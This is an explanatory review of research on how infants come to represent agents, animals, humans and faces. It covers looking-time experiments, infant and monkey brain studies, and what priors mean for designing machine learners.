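To show that babies understand an action as a means to an end, an experiment has to test whether they expect the action to change when circumstances do. *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, 1995) tested this with a cartoon. Twelve-month-olds watched a small circle approach a large one by jumping over a rectangle between them, until they were habituated. The rectangle then disappeared. In one test film the small circle jumped as before, and in the other it went straight across.

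The babies looked longer at the unnecessary jump, even though they had already seen the small circle jump and the straight path was new. If they had cared only about novel movement, they should have looked longer at the straight path. They seem to have expected the circle to take the shortest available route.

The babies might just have preferred watching jumps, so other babies saw films in which the rectangle stood behind the small circle from the start and the circle jumped for no reason. They then saw the same two test films, without the rectangle, but did not look longer at the jump. The babies' expectations therefore depended on whether the original jump had been useful. Csibra also reports the main result for nine-month-olds, but not for the six-month-olds tested.

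Babies also take efficiency into account when they watch real hands. Csibra describes an experiment in which 12-month-olds saw a hand touch one of two transparent boxes, open it and take out the toy. After the toys had swapped boxes, the babies expected the hand to go to the box that now held the same toy. They did not expect this if the toys had always been in front of the boxes, where opening a box would not help to get them. Babies of the same age can also work out a goal that nobody has reached. In another cartoon, a large ball chased a small one and went round a barrier because the gap was too narrow for it. After the gap had widened, 12-month-olds looked longer if the large ball still took the detour.

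More recent work supports the basic result. *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* includes a test of 24 babies aged 12 months, who again looked longer when a character took an unnecessary detour. The data were over 300 times more likely if babies have this preference than if they don't.

Gergely and colleagues first described the babies in their study as taking the "intentional stance", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting what something will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires. Gergely and Csibra later proposed a weaker "teleological stance", in which babies expect an action to be an efficient way to reach its end result in the given surroundings. This explains why babies expect the circle to stop jumping when the rectangle is gone, without requiring them to think that the circle knows it has gone. The looking times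 are compatible with either account.

### What infants infer about the insides of animals

In *Young Infants Have Biological Expectations About Animals*, Setoh, Wu and colleagues (2013) tested whether eight-month-olds expect animals to have insides, which babies rarely see. They showed the babies unfamiliar objects and then revealed that the objects were hollow. In one experiment, the objects were cans and boxes. Some moved by themselves, and some behaved like agents. *There's something inside* gives the example of a person interacting socially with the object. The babies looked longer at a hollow object only if it had both moved by itself and behaved like an agent. In another experiment, as National Geographic reported, the researchers covered a can in brown beaver fur. The babies looked longer at the hollow furry can if it had moved by itself, but not if it had stayed still. They also reacted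 when a furry, self-moving object rattled as though it were mostly empty.

This resembles the test that chick researchers have not yet tried, in which an animal has to apply what it learns from one cue to another. Fur and responsive behaviour have little in common, yet each led the babies to the same conclusion when combined with self-started movement. The natural explanation is that both pairs of cues led the babies to put the object in one category, roughly "animal", and to expect anything in that category to have filled insides, an expectation that an attention bias can't produce.

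Babies might still have learned this. A baby who has held a cat, or has been held by its parents, knows that warm moving things feel heavy and don't rattle. Researchers could test this by comparing babies from homes with and without pets, although even babies without pets have handled people. The results also depend on age and on the cue. *Animacy cues facilitate 10-month-olds' categorization of novel objects with similar insides* found that eyes alone were enough to direct ten-month-olds' attention to an object's insides. The older babies may have learned more in the extra two months, or eyes may be better evidence of animacy than fur, because some inanimate objects are also furry.

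Babies use an object's animal features to infer what makes it move, as well as what is inside it. If an inanimate object flies out from behind a screen, babies of 10 and 12 months expect to find a hand there. Kominsky and colleagues (2022), in *Infants' Attributions of Insides and Animacy in Causal Interactions*, explain that babies don't expect a hand if the object has fur, eyes and legs, presumably because they think it could have launched itself.

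### Human beings as a category

An infant could have a category of animals or agents without having a narrower category of human beings. Luca Bonatti and his colleagues looked for that narrower category with a task that Fei Xu and Susan Carey had developed in the 1990s. A toy duck comes out from one side of a screen and goes back, and then a ball does the same on the other side. An adult concludes that there are two objects behind the screen, and would be surprised if the screen dropped to reveal only one. Since the duck and the ball never appear together, the viewer has to use the difference between them to work out that there are two.

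Xu and Carey found that ten-month-olds were not surprised to see just one object. They proposed that babies under a year old keep track of things only as physical objects, without using categories such as "duck" or "ball" to count them. Bonatti and colleagues (2002), in *The Human First Hypothesis*, replied that babies have at least one such category, which is "human". Adi Zehavi Fogiel and colleagues later summarised these studies and a similar one from 2019 by Stavans and colleagues, which used dolls and a toy rabbit. The results were:

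| What appeared from behind the screen | Age | Did the babies expect two things? | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duck and ball | 10 months | No | Xu and Carey |
| Duck and ball | 12 months | Yes | Xu and Carey |
| Human-like and non-human-like object | 10 months | Yes | Bonatti and colleagues |
| Human-like and dog-like object | 10 months | Yes | Bonatti and colleagues |
| Two different human-like objects | 10 months | No | Bonatti and colleagues |
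| Doll and rabbit | 10 months | Yes | Stavans and colleagues |
| Two dolls with different hair | 10 months | No | Stavans and colleagues |

Ten-month-olds succeeded with a human-like object, which suggests that the task was not too demanding for them in general. Wilcox and Baillargeon (1998) had argued in *Object Individuation in Infancy* that Xu and Carey's babies failed because it was too demanding. In *Bases for Object Individuation in Infancy*, Van de Walle, Carey and Prevor also found the change with age when they measured reaching instead of looking. They hid objects in a box and recorded how long babies kept searching for one that should still be there. Twelve-month-olds could tell from the objects' features that there were two, but ten-month-olds needed to see them in different places.

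Babies' success with a human-like and a dog-like object is the best evidence for a category of humans, since both are animate. This evidence would be stronger if ten-month-olds failed with a dog and a rabbit, which would show that they treat humans as a special case rather than as one of several kinds of animal they can tell apart. Even if ten-month-olds clearly have a category of humans, it could be the first category they learn rather than an innate one.

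Babies learn individual faces much earlier than this, so the failures with two human-like objects mean that they did not use the difference between the two to work out how many people were there. Zehavi Fogiel, Hermes and colleagues (2023), in *Infants' biased individuation of in-group members*, found that it may matter whether the people belong to the baby's own group. They asked babies of about a year to choose between two colours and two foods, then showed them films of women who shared their tastes or had the opposite ones. Two similar-looking women in the same colours then went behind a curtain in turn, and the curtain opened to reveal only one. The babies were surprised only if the women wore the colour the baby had chosen. There were just 16 babies in each condition and the result was only narrowly significant, so it needs repeating.

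### Agents, social partners and helpers

The experiments with hands, boxes and circles test the agent system that Spelke proposes. She thinks babies begin to combine it with their separate system for social beings at about ten months.

Csibra had reached a similar position from different evidence. In his account, one system interprets actions as directed at goals and another interprets them as referring to things, as when someone looks or points at a car. A useful jump sets off the goal system, even if the jumper is a faceless circle. Eye contact or a prompt response sets off the reference system, so the baby follows the other's gaze. Csibra adds that some animals and some people with developmental disorders have one ability without the other. He found no evidence that babies up to a year old use what they learn through one system in the other, and proposed that the two combine during the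 second year, somewhat later than Spelke thinks.

The main evidence against such a late combination comes from experiments in which babies seem to prefer characters that help others. In the best-known experiment, which Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom introduced in 2007, a wooden shape with eyes struggles to climb a hill. One character pushes it up and another pushes it down. The experimenter then offers the baby both characters, and the baby usually reaches for the helper. To judge them this way, a six-month-old would already have to combine what the climber wants with how the others treat it.

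But a recent attempt across many laboratories failed to replicate the finding. *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited*, an updated meta-analysis, combined 181 results from 4,036 infants between birth and 32 months. It covered characters who helped others, comforted them or shared fairly. On average, 64 per cent of infants preferred the kinder character, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The preference was about the same at all ages, but studies with more infants found weaker preferences.

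If the true figure is 64 per cent, most small studies should fail to find a significant effect. A laboratory that tests 16 babies needs 13 of them to choose the helper for a significant result on the usual two-sided test, and would get that many only about 12 per cent of the time. When a field has many small studies with strong results and larger ones with weaker results, researchers usually suspect that small studies that found no effect went unpublished. The standard checks showed no sign of this here. Still, the coordinated replication deserves more weight than the average, because nobody could publish only the results from laboratories that found the effect.

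*Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* (2025) gives another reason for caution. The 12-month-olds in the study expected a character to approach its goal efficiently, but gave no sign of understanding that a helper acts to benefit another character. Spelke's account is still tenable after these results, mostly because the evidence against it has weakened.

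### Learning by association and learning by doing

The psychologist David Rakison doubts that babies need an inborn category or a special system for agents. In his account, babies notice movement and the parts that move, such as legs, and learn by ordinary association that things with legs tend to start moving by themselves. After enough examples, they expect movement when they see legs. The category "animal" results from many such associations.

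*Infants' rapid learning about self-propelled objects* shows that seven-month-olds quickly learn which of two toys moves by itself. It also describes an earlier experiment with a ball and a furry toy animal with a face. Babies saw the two joined together and wriggling, so that either could have been causing the movement. When the toys lay apart and still again, the babies looked longer at the animal than they had before the toys moved, as if they expected it to move. This could be because they had learned that faces and fur go with movement, or because they have an inborn category of animals.

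The self-moving box is harder for Rakison's account to explain, because it had no legs, fur or face. He could answer that five-month-olds have often seen people move towards things and pick them up, and that they generalise from the movement alone. But they would then have learned something as abstract as "things that start by themselves tend to return to the same target", and showing that five months of ordinary experience is enough for this would take a detailed model of the learning.

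Another learning account holds that babies understand a reach mainly by matching it to their own experience of reaching. Three-month-olds can't yet pick things up, and in Woodward's task they look equally long whichever toy the hand grasps. In 2005 Jessica Sommerville, Woodward and Amy Needham gave three-month-olds mittens that stuck to toys, so the babies could pick toys up by swiping at them. After a few minutes of this, the babies looked longer when someone else reached for a new toy. Babies who watched the reaches before they played with the mittens did not.

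*Goal representation in the infant brain* raises the obvious objection to this account that babies attribute goals to things whose movements they could never perform, such as a cardboard box sliding across a stage. Shari Liu, Neon Brooks and Elizabeth Spelke tested the account more directly in 2019, with 152 three-month-olds who had not had the mitten training. If a person's touch made an object change, for instance by lighting up, the babies looked longer when she reached for it by a needlessly long route. They did not look longer if there was a short gap between her hand and the object and a delay before it changed, or if she just picked the object up. Woo and colleagues (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, also found that babies could infer the goals of reaches before they could reach for things themselves.

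So babies don't need to have reached for things before they can expect a reach to be efficient. This is consistent with the mittens making a difference in Woodward's task, because a three-month-old may expect people to bring about changes efficiently but not yet know that picking up a toy is a change worth making. Playing with the mittens or seeing a toy light up could teach it that.

### How reliable looking times are

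Most of these experiments tested no more than a few dozen babies, and critics have long doubted that longer looking means surprise. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000) argued that babies may look longer at an event because of how new or familiar it is compared with what they have just seen, whether or not it is impossible. They suggested using every event both to familiarize babies and to test them, so that researchers could separate the effects of novelty, familiarity and impossibility.

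Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, tested the criticism on 76 studies with 1,899 babies between 3 and 12 months old. Some studies were about objects and others about agents, and they included infant experiments behind the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, a set of tests that researchers have also given to machines. For each study Kunin and colleagues calculated two differences:

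surprise effect = looking at the unexpected event − looking at the expected event

novelty effect = looking at the expected event − looking at the last repeated event

In the cartoon of the circles, for instance, the novelty effect is how much longer babies look at the new straight path than at the last of the repeated jumps over the rectangle. The surprise effect is how much longer they look at the unnecessary jump than at the straight path.

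On average, babies looked 2.1 seconds longer at unexpected events, an increase of about 25 per cent. This effect of 0.29 standard deviations is small but clearly above zero, and similar to the novelty effect of 0.24. Babies looked longer at the unexpected events in 62 of the 76 studies, and the size of the effect did not differ between agents and objects.

Different factors predicted the sizes of the novelty and surprise effects. Babies who got bored with the repeated event faster showed a larger novelty effect but no larger surprise effect. The surprise effect was smaller in studies of older babies, but the novelty effect did not depend on age. Kunin and colleagues conclude that at least partly separate processes guide babies' looking. The results are good evidence against the idea that the method measures only novelty, because the same factors should then make both effects larger.

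Publication bias may have exaggerated the average. One test suggested that small studies with weak results were missing from the data, while another did not. When Kunin and colleagues corrected for missing studies, the surprise effect fell but stayed above zero, at 0.17 or 0.23 depending on the method. An average over 76 studies does not show that each one is right, and a single result with 16 babies could easily be wrong. Many laboratories have repeated the experiments on efficient action and Woodward's task in different forms, so those findings are more secure than the ones about the insides of animals or shirt colours.

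### Why an early expectation need not be innate

A well-controlled looking-time experiment can show that babies of a certain age tell two events apart, and on what basis. For example, the control films in which the circle jumped for no reason rule out a simple liking for jumps. But the experiment cannot show whether babies learned to expect efficiency or were born expecting it, because they would look at the films in the same way in either case.

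Testing younger babies does not settle whether the expectations are there from the start. Surprise effects were larger in younger babies, but experimenters choose tests to suit each age and usually save the harder ones for older babies. Younger babies also looked longer at everything, which leaves more room for differences in looking time. Even the youngest babies in the data were three months old, so they had already had time to learn.

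Failure at an early age is no easier to interpret. The six-month-olds who did not react to the unnecessary jump may not yet have had the expectation, or they may have had it but found the cartoon too hard to follow. Following it requires seeing the barrier as an obstacle, remembering the path and noticing that the obstacle has gone, and these skills develop separately from the expectation. By the time most babies can manage these tests, they have had months to learn about people.

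## Evidence from the brain

A baby in a brain scanner only has to keep still and look, while a looking-time experiment requires it to follow and remember a series of events. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks the flow of oxygen-rich blood, which increases where neurons are active. Researchers can use it to look for a distinction between animals and other things at an age when babies' behaviour gives little sign of one.

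### Animals and other things at two months

O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex*, scanned 130 babies in Dublin at about two months old and got usable data from 101 of them. They repeated the scans at nine months, with usable data from 44 babies, and compared both ages with 17 adults. The babies lay awake in the scanner, listening to nursery rhymes, while pictures appeared above them and grew larger. The 36 pictures showed cats, crabs, birds, squirrels, rubber ducks, dishes, food, towels, fences, trees, shopping carts and supermarket shelves, with three pictures of each.

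The main results come from the ventral visual cortex, a region on the underside of the brain that adults use to recognise what they see. Each picture produced a pattern of stronger and weaker activity across this region. The researchers measured how similar the patterns were for every pair of pictures, always taking the two patterns from different babies, and averaged the results into a table of similarities. They then made a second table showing what the similarities would be if the brain only separated animate from inanimate things, so that a cat and a crab count as alike, and a cat and a fence as different. The correlation between the two tables measures how closely the brain activity follows this division, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match.

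Animals might also produce similar activity just because their pictures have similar outlines or colours. The researchers therefore removed the effects of four visual features: size, elongation, colour and compactness. They did the same for a model that separated large inanimate things from small ones. These correlations remained:

| Age | Animate or inanimate | Large or small inanimate |
|---|---|---|
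| 2 months | 0.198 | 0.089 |
| 9 months | 0.552 | 0.299 |
| Adult | 0.657 | 0.263 |

The match with animacy at two months is weak but clearly above zero. Younger babies move more in the scanner, which blurs the data and could make their brains look less organised than they are. However, the main findings held in a smaller sample of babies who moved less.

These results are for groups. Each baby's data were so noisy that its activity at two months resembled its own activity at nine months no more than it resembled another baby's, so we can't tell whether every two-month-old has the distinction.

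It is also unclear how much the distinction has to do with animacy. At every age, the rubber duck produced activity like that for the animals, so the researchers classed it as animate. Adults know that a rubber duck isn't alive, so this part of the brain seems to sort things by how they look. The rubber duck and all the animals have eyes, which the four visual features don't take into account, so a response to eyes or heads could explain part of the match. Newly hatched chicks have a preference for eyes or heads, though they aren't known to have a category of animals.

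O'Doherty and colleagues left out human faces because earlier studies had already found special responses to them in infants. The babies' interest in people therefore can't explain the result, but it also leaves open whether their brains group people with animals or separately. In The Transmitter's *Infant visual system categorizes common objects by 2 months of age*, O'Doherty says that the babies can distinguish a cat but may not know what a cat is. The scans show at most that the babies have a category, not that they expect its members to behave in any particular way.

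### An early template or two months of learning

This result could mean that the babies' brains started with a rough template that separates animals from other things, or that they learned the distinction in two months.

Two-month-olds have blurred sight and poor colour vision, and few can have met a crab or a squirrel. O'Doherty and colleagues take the poor sight as a reason to doubt that experience explains everything. But a two-month-old has been awake for several hundred hours, much of that time close to people and perhaps a pet, and might generalise from them to a squirrel. The match with animacy also nearly triples by nine months, although brain growth could contribute to that as well as learning. O'Doherty and colleagues suggest that evolution has prepared the visual cortex to separate categories roughly and that experience fills in the detail.

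The researchers compared the babies with AlexNet, an artificial neural network for recognising images, to see what visual experience alone could supply. They used one version with random connections, one trained on labelled pictures and one trained on unlabelled pictures. They put the same 36 pictures through each version, made a table of similarities from its internal activity, and compared that table with the one from the babies' brains.

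The trained network matched the brain better than the untrained one at every age, and training without labels gave similar results. So ordinary pictures contain enough regularities to produce much of the structure in a two-month-old's visual cortex, even if nobody points out which things are animals. This removes one argument for an inborn template, the claim that a learner could not get this structure from pictures alone.

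This doesn't show that the babies did learn it, because their brain activity would match the trained network just as well if evolution had tuned their brains to the same regularities. The network also learned from a huge collection of sharp photographs. A fairer comparison would use a network trained only on what a baby sees in its first two months, with the same blur. If that network did not separate animals from other things, the case for an inborn template would be much stronger.

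Even the untrained network has a kind of built-in structure, because its random connections sit in a fixed architecture. Activity in babies' early visual cortex resembled activity in the untrained network more than adults' did. The architecture may contribute a good deal to how a network responds to faces. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, found units in an untrained network that responded selectively to faces. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, trained AlexNet after removing every picture that contained a face. The network still developed a group of units that responded mainly to faces, though less exclusively than in a network trained with faces, and it showed no significant deficit in telling faces apart.

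Nobody had built a category of faces into these networks. Finding neurons in a newborn's brain that respond selectively to faces would therefore not be enough to show that they evolved to do so, because the selectivity might be a by-product of how layers of simple visual detectors combine.

### Face areas in human infants

Face-selective areas are parts of the brain that respond more to faces than to anything else a person sees. Saxe and Kosakowski (2025), in *Origins of face responses in the human cortex*, describe three of them in adults:

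- The fusiform face area, on the underside of the brain, responds to almost any face, including a black-and-white silhouette. Stimulating it electrically can make a person see a face that isn't there.
- Part of the superior temporal sulcus, a long groove on the side of the brain, responds best to moving faces and also to voices.
- Part of the medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, responds most to faces that matter personally to the viewer, such as a friend's.

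In an experiment by Amy Skerry and Rebecca Saxe, adults watched happy and sad faces, along with cartoons in which a faceless shape reached or missed its goal, or joined a group or was shut out. A computer program learned to tell happy faces from sad ones by the patterns of brain activity the faces produced. With activity from the medial prefrontal cortex, but not from the other two areas, it could also tell the happy cartoons from the sad ones. So in adults, the medial prefrontal cortex represents something about how an agent is faring that doesn't depend on the agent having a face.

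The cortex matures physically from back to front. If face areas develop in the same order, the fusiform area should become selective first and the prefrontal area much later, after the child has learned what faces mean. An early fMRI study with a small sample found that infants' face areas responded as strongly to objects as to faces, which seemed consistent with slow development. Heather Kosakowski and colleagues later obtained usable scans from 65 babies between two and nine months old. All three areas responded more to faces than to hands and feet, toys or landscapes, even in babies under five months. No area clearly developed before the others.

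The new results are evidence against the view that babies first see faces and only slowly come to find them meaningful. They don't rule out learning, since even the youngest babies had spent two months with people. They also don't show that an infant's prefrontal cortex does everything an adult's does, because the babies did not see the faceless cartoons.

### Monkeys raised without seeing faces

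Two laboratories have raised monkeys without letting them see faces, and they reached opposite conclusions. Sugita (2008), in *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*, kept ten infant monkeys from seeing any face for 6 to 24 months. He reported that when they then saw photographs, they preferred human and monkey faces and could tell individual faces of both kinds apart. Each monkey next saw either human or monkey faces for a month, and afterwards it could tell apart only faces of the species it had seen. This fits Morton and Johnson's account of newborn babies, in which learning refines an inborn bias towards faces.

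For *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation* (2017), Arcaro, Schade and colleagues raised three macaques by hand while wearing welders' masks. The monkeys had toys, human playmates and furry dummies that moved, and they could hear and smell other monkeys behind a curtain. Macaques normally develop four or five face-selective areas, called face patches, by about 200 days of age. The three monkeys raised without seeing faces had weak, inconsistent or no face patches, but they did have patches for hands, bodies and scenes in the usual places. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, a later review, reports that the same monkeys' face areas never reached normal strength, even after they began seeing faces.

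Arcaro and colleagues also recorded where the monkeys looked in 19 pictures that contained both faces and hands. All four normally raised monkeys looked more at the faces, and all three deprived monkeys looked more at the hands. People wearing gloves had fed the deprived monkeys and played with them every day, so these monkeys had good reason to be interested in hands.

The two experiments may conflict less than they seem to. According to Arcaro and colleagues, Sugita's deprived monkeys showed no statistically significant preference for faces over objects and no statistically significant ability to tell faces apart, though his normally raised monkeys showed both. This weakens his evidence, but it does not show that the deprived monkeys lacked the preference, because an experiment with so few animals can easily miss a real effect.

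Arcaro and colleagues conclude that looking at faces is learned. But to preserve the deprivation, they did not show their deprived monkeys any faces until 90 days of age, and an inborn preference could have faded by then. Chicks' preference for changes of speed fades even in the dark. Human babies' preference for simple face-like patterns declines at around two months, and macaques develop faster than humans. Arcaro and colleagues reply that a preference that disappears without experience is weak and hard to distinguish from a learned one. That is a fair point about tests at 90 days, but earlier tests could distinguish an inborn preference from a learned one. *Face processing in animal models* describes research on rhesus macaques that had seen no faces by three weeks of age, and says it supports an early, coarse representation of faces.

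Monkeys most likely start with some bias towards faces but need to see faces to develop face patches. Arcaro and colleagues propose that the patches appear in the same places in every monkey because of a map that newborns already have in the visual cortex. In this map, neighbouring parts of the cortex respond to neighbouring parts of what the eye sees, and some parts respond mainly to the centre of view. Monkeys look straight at faces, so faces repeatedly activate these parts, which become specialised for them. Scenes fill the edges of view and activate other parts. On this account, the brain needs an inborn map of space to develop face patches, but not an inborn category of faces.

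The account still has to explain why infants look at faces in the first place. Arcaro and colleagues suggest that faces are rewarding, and that infants may also be drawn to movement or animacy. So even these critics of inborn face areas allow for an attention bias like the one newly hatched chicks show.

### People blind from birth, and the social account

Face areas do not depend only on looking straight at faces, because people who have never seen also have them. In people born blind, the areas that normally respond to faces respond to sounds that faces make, such as laughing, chewing, whistling and blowing a kiss. The pattern of responses is similar enough to that of sighted people that researchers can use it to tell, from a sighted person's brain activity, whether that person is watching faces or scenes. It also appears in people born without eyes, whose brains have never had visual input.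 Ratan Murty and colleagues (2020), in *Visual experience is not necessary for the development of face-selectivity*, got a similar result by having blind people feel 3D-printed faces and other objects.

The findings show that something other than visual input can make these parts of the brain respond to faces. But these people had plenty of experience of other people through hearing and touch, so the areas may not contain an inborn category of faces.

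Powell, Kosakowski and Saxe, in *Social Origins of Cortical Face Areas*, propose that face areas in the cortex develop through social motivation, together with inborn connections to the medial prefrontal cortex. Babies want friendly exchanges with someone who responds to them. If a partner's face suddenly goes still, a baby looks away and seems less happy. Young babies even lose interest in a moving, talking face when a recording that doesn't respond to them replaces the live person. Powell and colleagues therefore argue that after the first weeks, babies look at faces mainly to find responsive partners.

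This motivation could shape the brain in two ways. It could keep the baby looking at faces, which would give ordinary visual learning more examples of them. Or the medial prefrontal cortex, which responds to valued social contact, could have inborn connections to the future face areas. When a parent strokes a baby and talks to it face to face, signals through these connections would strengthen the response to whatever the baby is seeing, which is usually a face. In a blind baby, the same connections would strengthen responses to voices and touch.

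Powell and colleagues accept that the map of visual space contributes to the formation of face patches, and that an inborn template for face-like patterns may too, but they think neither is enough. One reason is that monkeys raised without seeing faces looked at hands as much as other monkeys look at faces, yet hands did not take over the places where face patches normally form. They admit that the different shapes of hands and faces could explain this. Another reason is that babies' responses to faces are stronger on the right side of the brain, although the map is the same on both sides.

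Livingstone, Arcaro and Schade (2018) replied in *Cortex Is Cortex* that principles common to the whole cortex are enough to explain face areas. They accept that older parts of the brain, below the cortex, guide infants' earliest looking at faces, but they reject the idea of a face template. In a longer review, *Universal Mechanisms and the Development of the Face Network*, Arcaro, Schade and Livingstone (2019) questioned whether the brain has any developmental programme specific to faces.

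The social account predicted that social responses in the prefrontal cortex would appear early enough to guide the face areas. When Powell and colleagues proposed it, most of the evidence for these responses came from babies of four months or more, which might have been too late. The later scans support the account on this point, since the prefrontal area was already face-selective in the group aged two to five months. But Saxe and Kosakowski acknowledge that the areas could still have developed independently, or that the influence could run in both directions.

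A stronger test would separate faces from social contact. Powell and colleagues predict that an infant who saw faces only in still photographs, and was rewarded with juice, would develop abnormal face areas. If some other display responded to the infant as a social partner does, the face areas could become specialised for that display instead. Experimenters could try this with infant monkeys by having their carers wear a panel of lights that responded to everything the infant did.

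If Powell and colleagues are right, an interest in things that respond is innate, and so are the connections that let this interest shape vision. Together, these would be closer to Spelke's proposed system for social beings than to a category of human faces. A baby could then learn to recognise people without starting with any idea of what they look like.

### A brain injury on the first day of life

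Brain damage can remove knowledge of one kind of thing and spare another. Some adults who have had a brain injury or infection can describe tools and furniture but not animals. An adult's brain has had decades to organise knowledge, so we can learn little from these cases about how that organisation began.

*Genetic and Environmental Influences on the Organisation of Semantic Memory in the Brain* (Farah and Rabinowitz, 2003) describes a more informative patient, Adam. He had meningitis when he was one day old, which damaged the visual areas at the back of his brain on both sides. At 16 he knew roughly as much about non-living things as other people his age, but much less about living things. He also had severe difficulty recognising faces.

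In young brains, healthy tissue can often take over a function from damaged tissue. If any healthy part of the cortex could learn about living things, Adam's should have done so over 16 years, as it did for non-living things. Farah and Rabinowitz concluded that the brain's use of different tissue for the two kinds of knowledge is fixed before it has any experience of living or non-living things.

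Adam's poor vision might explain why he knew less about living things. Animals often differ only in fine detail, whereas a chair and a hammer have very different shapes and we can handle both. Farah and Rabinowitz therefore also asked him about facts that can't be seen, and he did badly on those too when they concerned living things. This makes a purely visual explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it, because a child who can't tell animals apart may pay less attention when people talk about them.

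Adam is also a single patient. In studies like this, "living things" usually includes fruit and vegetables, and a brain area needed for knowledge of both dogs and carrots would not show that the brain has a category of agents.

### What location and timing can establish

Face areas appear in nearly the same place in everyone, but this does not prove that evolution assigned that place to faces. Literate adults have an area that responds to written words, and its location also varies little from person to person, yet writing is much too recent for evolution to have provided an area for it. Arcaro and colleagues mention similar areas for buildings, and for symbols in monkeys trained to recognise them.

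Op de Beeck, Pillet and Ritchie say three things determine where an area for a learned category will form. The tissue must already respond to the category's visual properties, be at a suitable stage of visual processing, and have the right connections to parts of the brain outside vision. Reading fits this well, since Powell and colleagues attribute the word area's position on the left side to its connections with language areas. A fixed location is therefore evidence of inborn wiring, which many different categories could use. Showing that the wiring exists for the sake of animals or people would take further evidence. Adam's case comes closest, because other healthy tissue did not take over.

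The age at which selectivity appears does not settle whether it is innate, in brain scans or in looking-time experiments, because early selectivity may be learned and late selectivity may mature without learning. Scans can also miss an area because of the equipment or the sample, as early scans of infants' face areas may have done. The order in which areas develop is weak evidence about what is inborn. O'Doherty and colleagues found that at two months the ventral cortex already had categories, but they found no sign of them in the lateral occipital cortex, which helps adults perceive shape. This finding counts against a strict progression from simple features to categories, but either learning or an inborn template could explain it.

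Arcaro and colleagues say the most convincing evidence for inborn category areas would be finding them at birth or finding a gene that marks them. Nobody had reported either when they wrote. Scanning babies in their first days of life would leave much less time for learning to have shaped these areas. But some networks respond to faces without training, so a similar response in newborns might not be evidence of an inborn category. Researchers would also need to check whether the newborn's response extends to animals with very different shapes, such as a snake and a crab.

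## Arguments for and against building categories into a learner

Even if infants are born expecting self-moving things to have goals, a designer has to decide whether to build that expectation into a machine or let the machine learn it. A built-in expectation speeds up or slows down the machine's learning depending on whether it is right.

### When a prior helps and when it hurts

Imagine two learners that watch objects start moving by themselves and estimate what proportion of these objects pursue goals. To keep things simple, they can always tell afterwards whether an object had a goal. Each learner starts with a beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion. Beta(a, b) works roughly as if the learner had already seen a objects with goals and b objects without:

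estimate = (a + objects seen with goals) ÷ (a + b + all objects seen)

The first learner starts from Beta(1, 1), under which every proportion is equally likely, so its initial estimate is 0.50. The second starts from Beta(18, 2), which gives an initial estimate of 0.90.

Both learners now see three objects, all of which pursue goals. The first learner's estimate rises to 4/5, or 0.80, and the second's to 21/23, or 0.91. If the true proportion is 0.90, the second learner's estimate was correct before it saw any objects. The first needs to see about 14 objects, with about 90% of them pursuing goals, to get within 0.05 of that proportion.

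Suppose instead that both learners start in a windy yard, where most of the things that seem to move by themselves are leaves and plastic bags, and only a fifth pursue goals.

| Objects seen | Objects with goals | Estimate from Beta(1, 1) | Estimate from Beta(18, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

The first learner gets within 0.05 of the truth after 10 objects, and the second needs 260. So a learner with the prior needs about 14 fewer objects where the prior is right and 250 more where it is wrong. The prior can still be worth having if the learner rarely encounters windy yards, or if early mistakes have serious consequences.

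The second learner's prior is soft, so enough data will correct it. A third learner might have a hard prior that gives no probability to any proportion below 0.50. In the windy yard, its estimate would fall towards 0.50 but never below it, however many leaves it saw.

All three learners also make a less obvious hard assumption by keeping a single tally for everything that starts moving by itself. If furry self-starters nearly always pursued goals and flat ones hardly ever did, none of the learners could find this out, because they don't record fur or shape. A designer can therefore give a machine soft expectations about agents and still fix the category of agents permanently.

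### The case for a head start

In *Nativism and empiricism in artificial intelligence*, Long (2024) separates two claims for built-in knowledge. One is that a machine cannot reach human-level intelligence without it. The other is that building it in is the most practical way to reach that level. The two learners can illustrate only the second claim, because the one with the flat prior always succeeds eventually.

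*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) makes an influential argument for early knowledge. It proposes that machines need the "start-up software" that children have long before they try to learn something like a video game. This software consists of intuitive physics, such as knowing that objects are solid and persist, and intuitive psychology, the understanding that others have goals and beliefs.

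Their example is a child who watches an expert play an unfamiliar game. The child assumes that the figure on the screen is an agent that seeks rewards and avoids punishments. If the figure goes out of its way to touch coins and steers around skulls, the child can infer that coins are good and skulls are bad without losing a life. A learner without this assumption may have to run into skulls to find out that they are bad. The assumption spares the child much more than a few observations, because it lets the child draw conclusions about everything the agent approaches or avoids.

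This is an argument for having the knowledge early, wherever it comes from. Lake and colleagues say that start-up software is useful whether a child learned it or was born with it, and that a neural network might acquire it from earlier tasks. In a reply to critics quoted by Long, they deny taking a strong stance on "designing versus learning". Someone who wants a machine to learn about agents from a lot of video before it plays any games could accept the whole argument. The *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (2018) makes a similar argument, calling objects, agents and places building blocks of human common sense and offering research on infants as a guide for machines that learn like children.

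Research on young animals gives better support for inborn structure. *Priors in Animal and Artificial Intelligence* (Versace, Martinho-Truswell and colleagues, 2018) argues that suitable priors could help machines cope with new situations, as they seem to help precocial animals, which can see and move soon after birth. A crude bias leads a chick to the hen, and the chick learns what she looks like by imprinting. The chicks that Wang and colleagues tested were also quickest to learn colours that are uncommon in nature, perhaps because such colours make it easier to tell a companion from the background.

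It is hard for a designer to know which priors are suitable. Natural selection fitted the chick's priors to the nest because chicks with worse priors left fewer offspring. A designer has no such history of selection to draw on for a new machine in a new place. In a factory, a robot with the chick's bias towards self-moving things might at first attend mostly to fans and conveyor belts.

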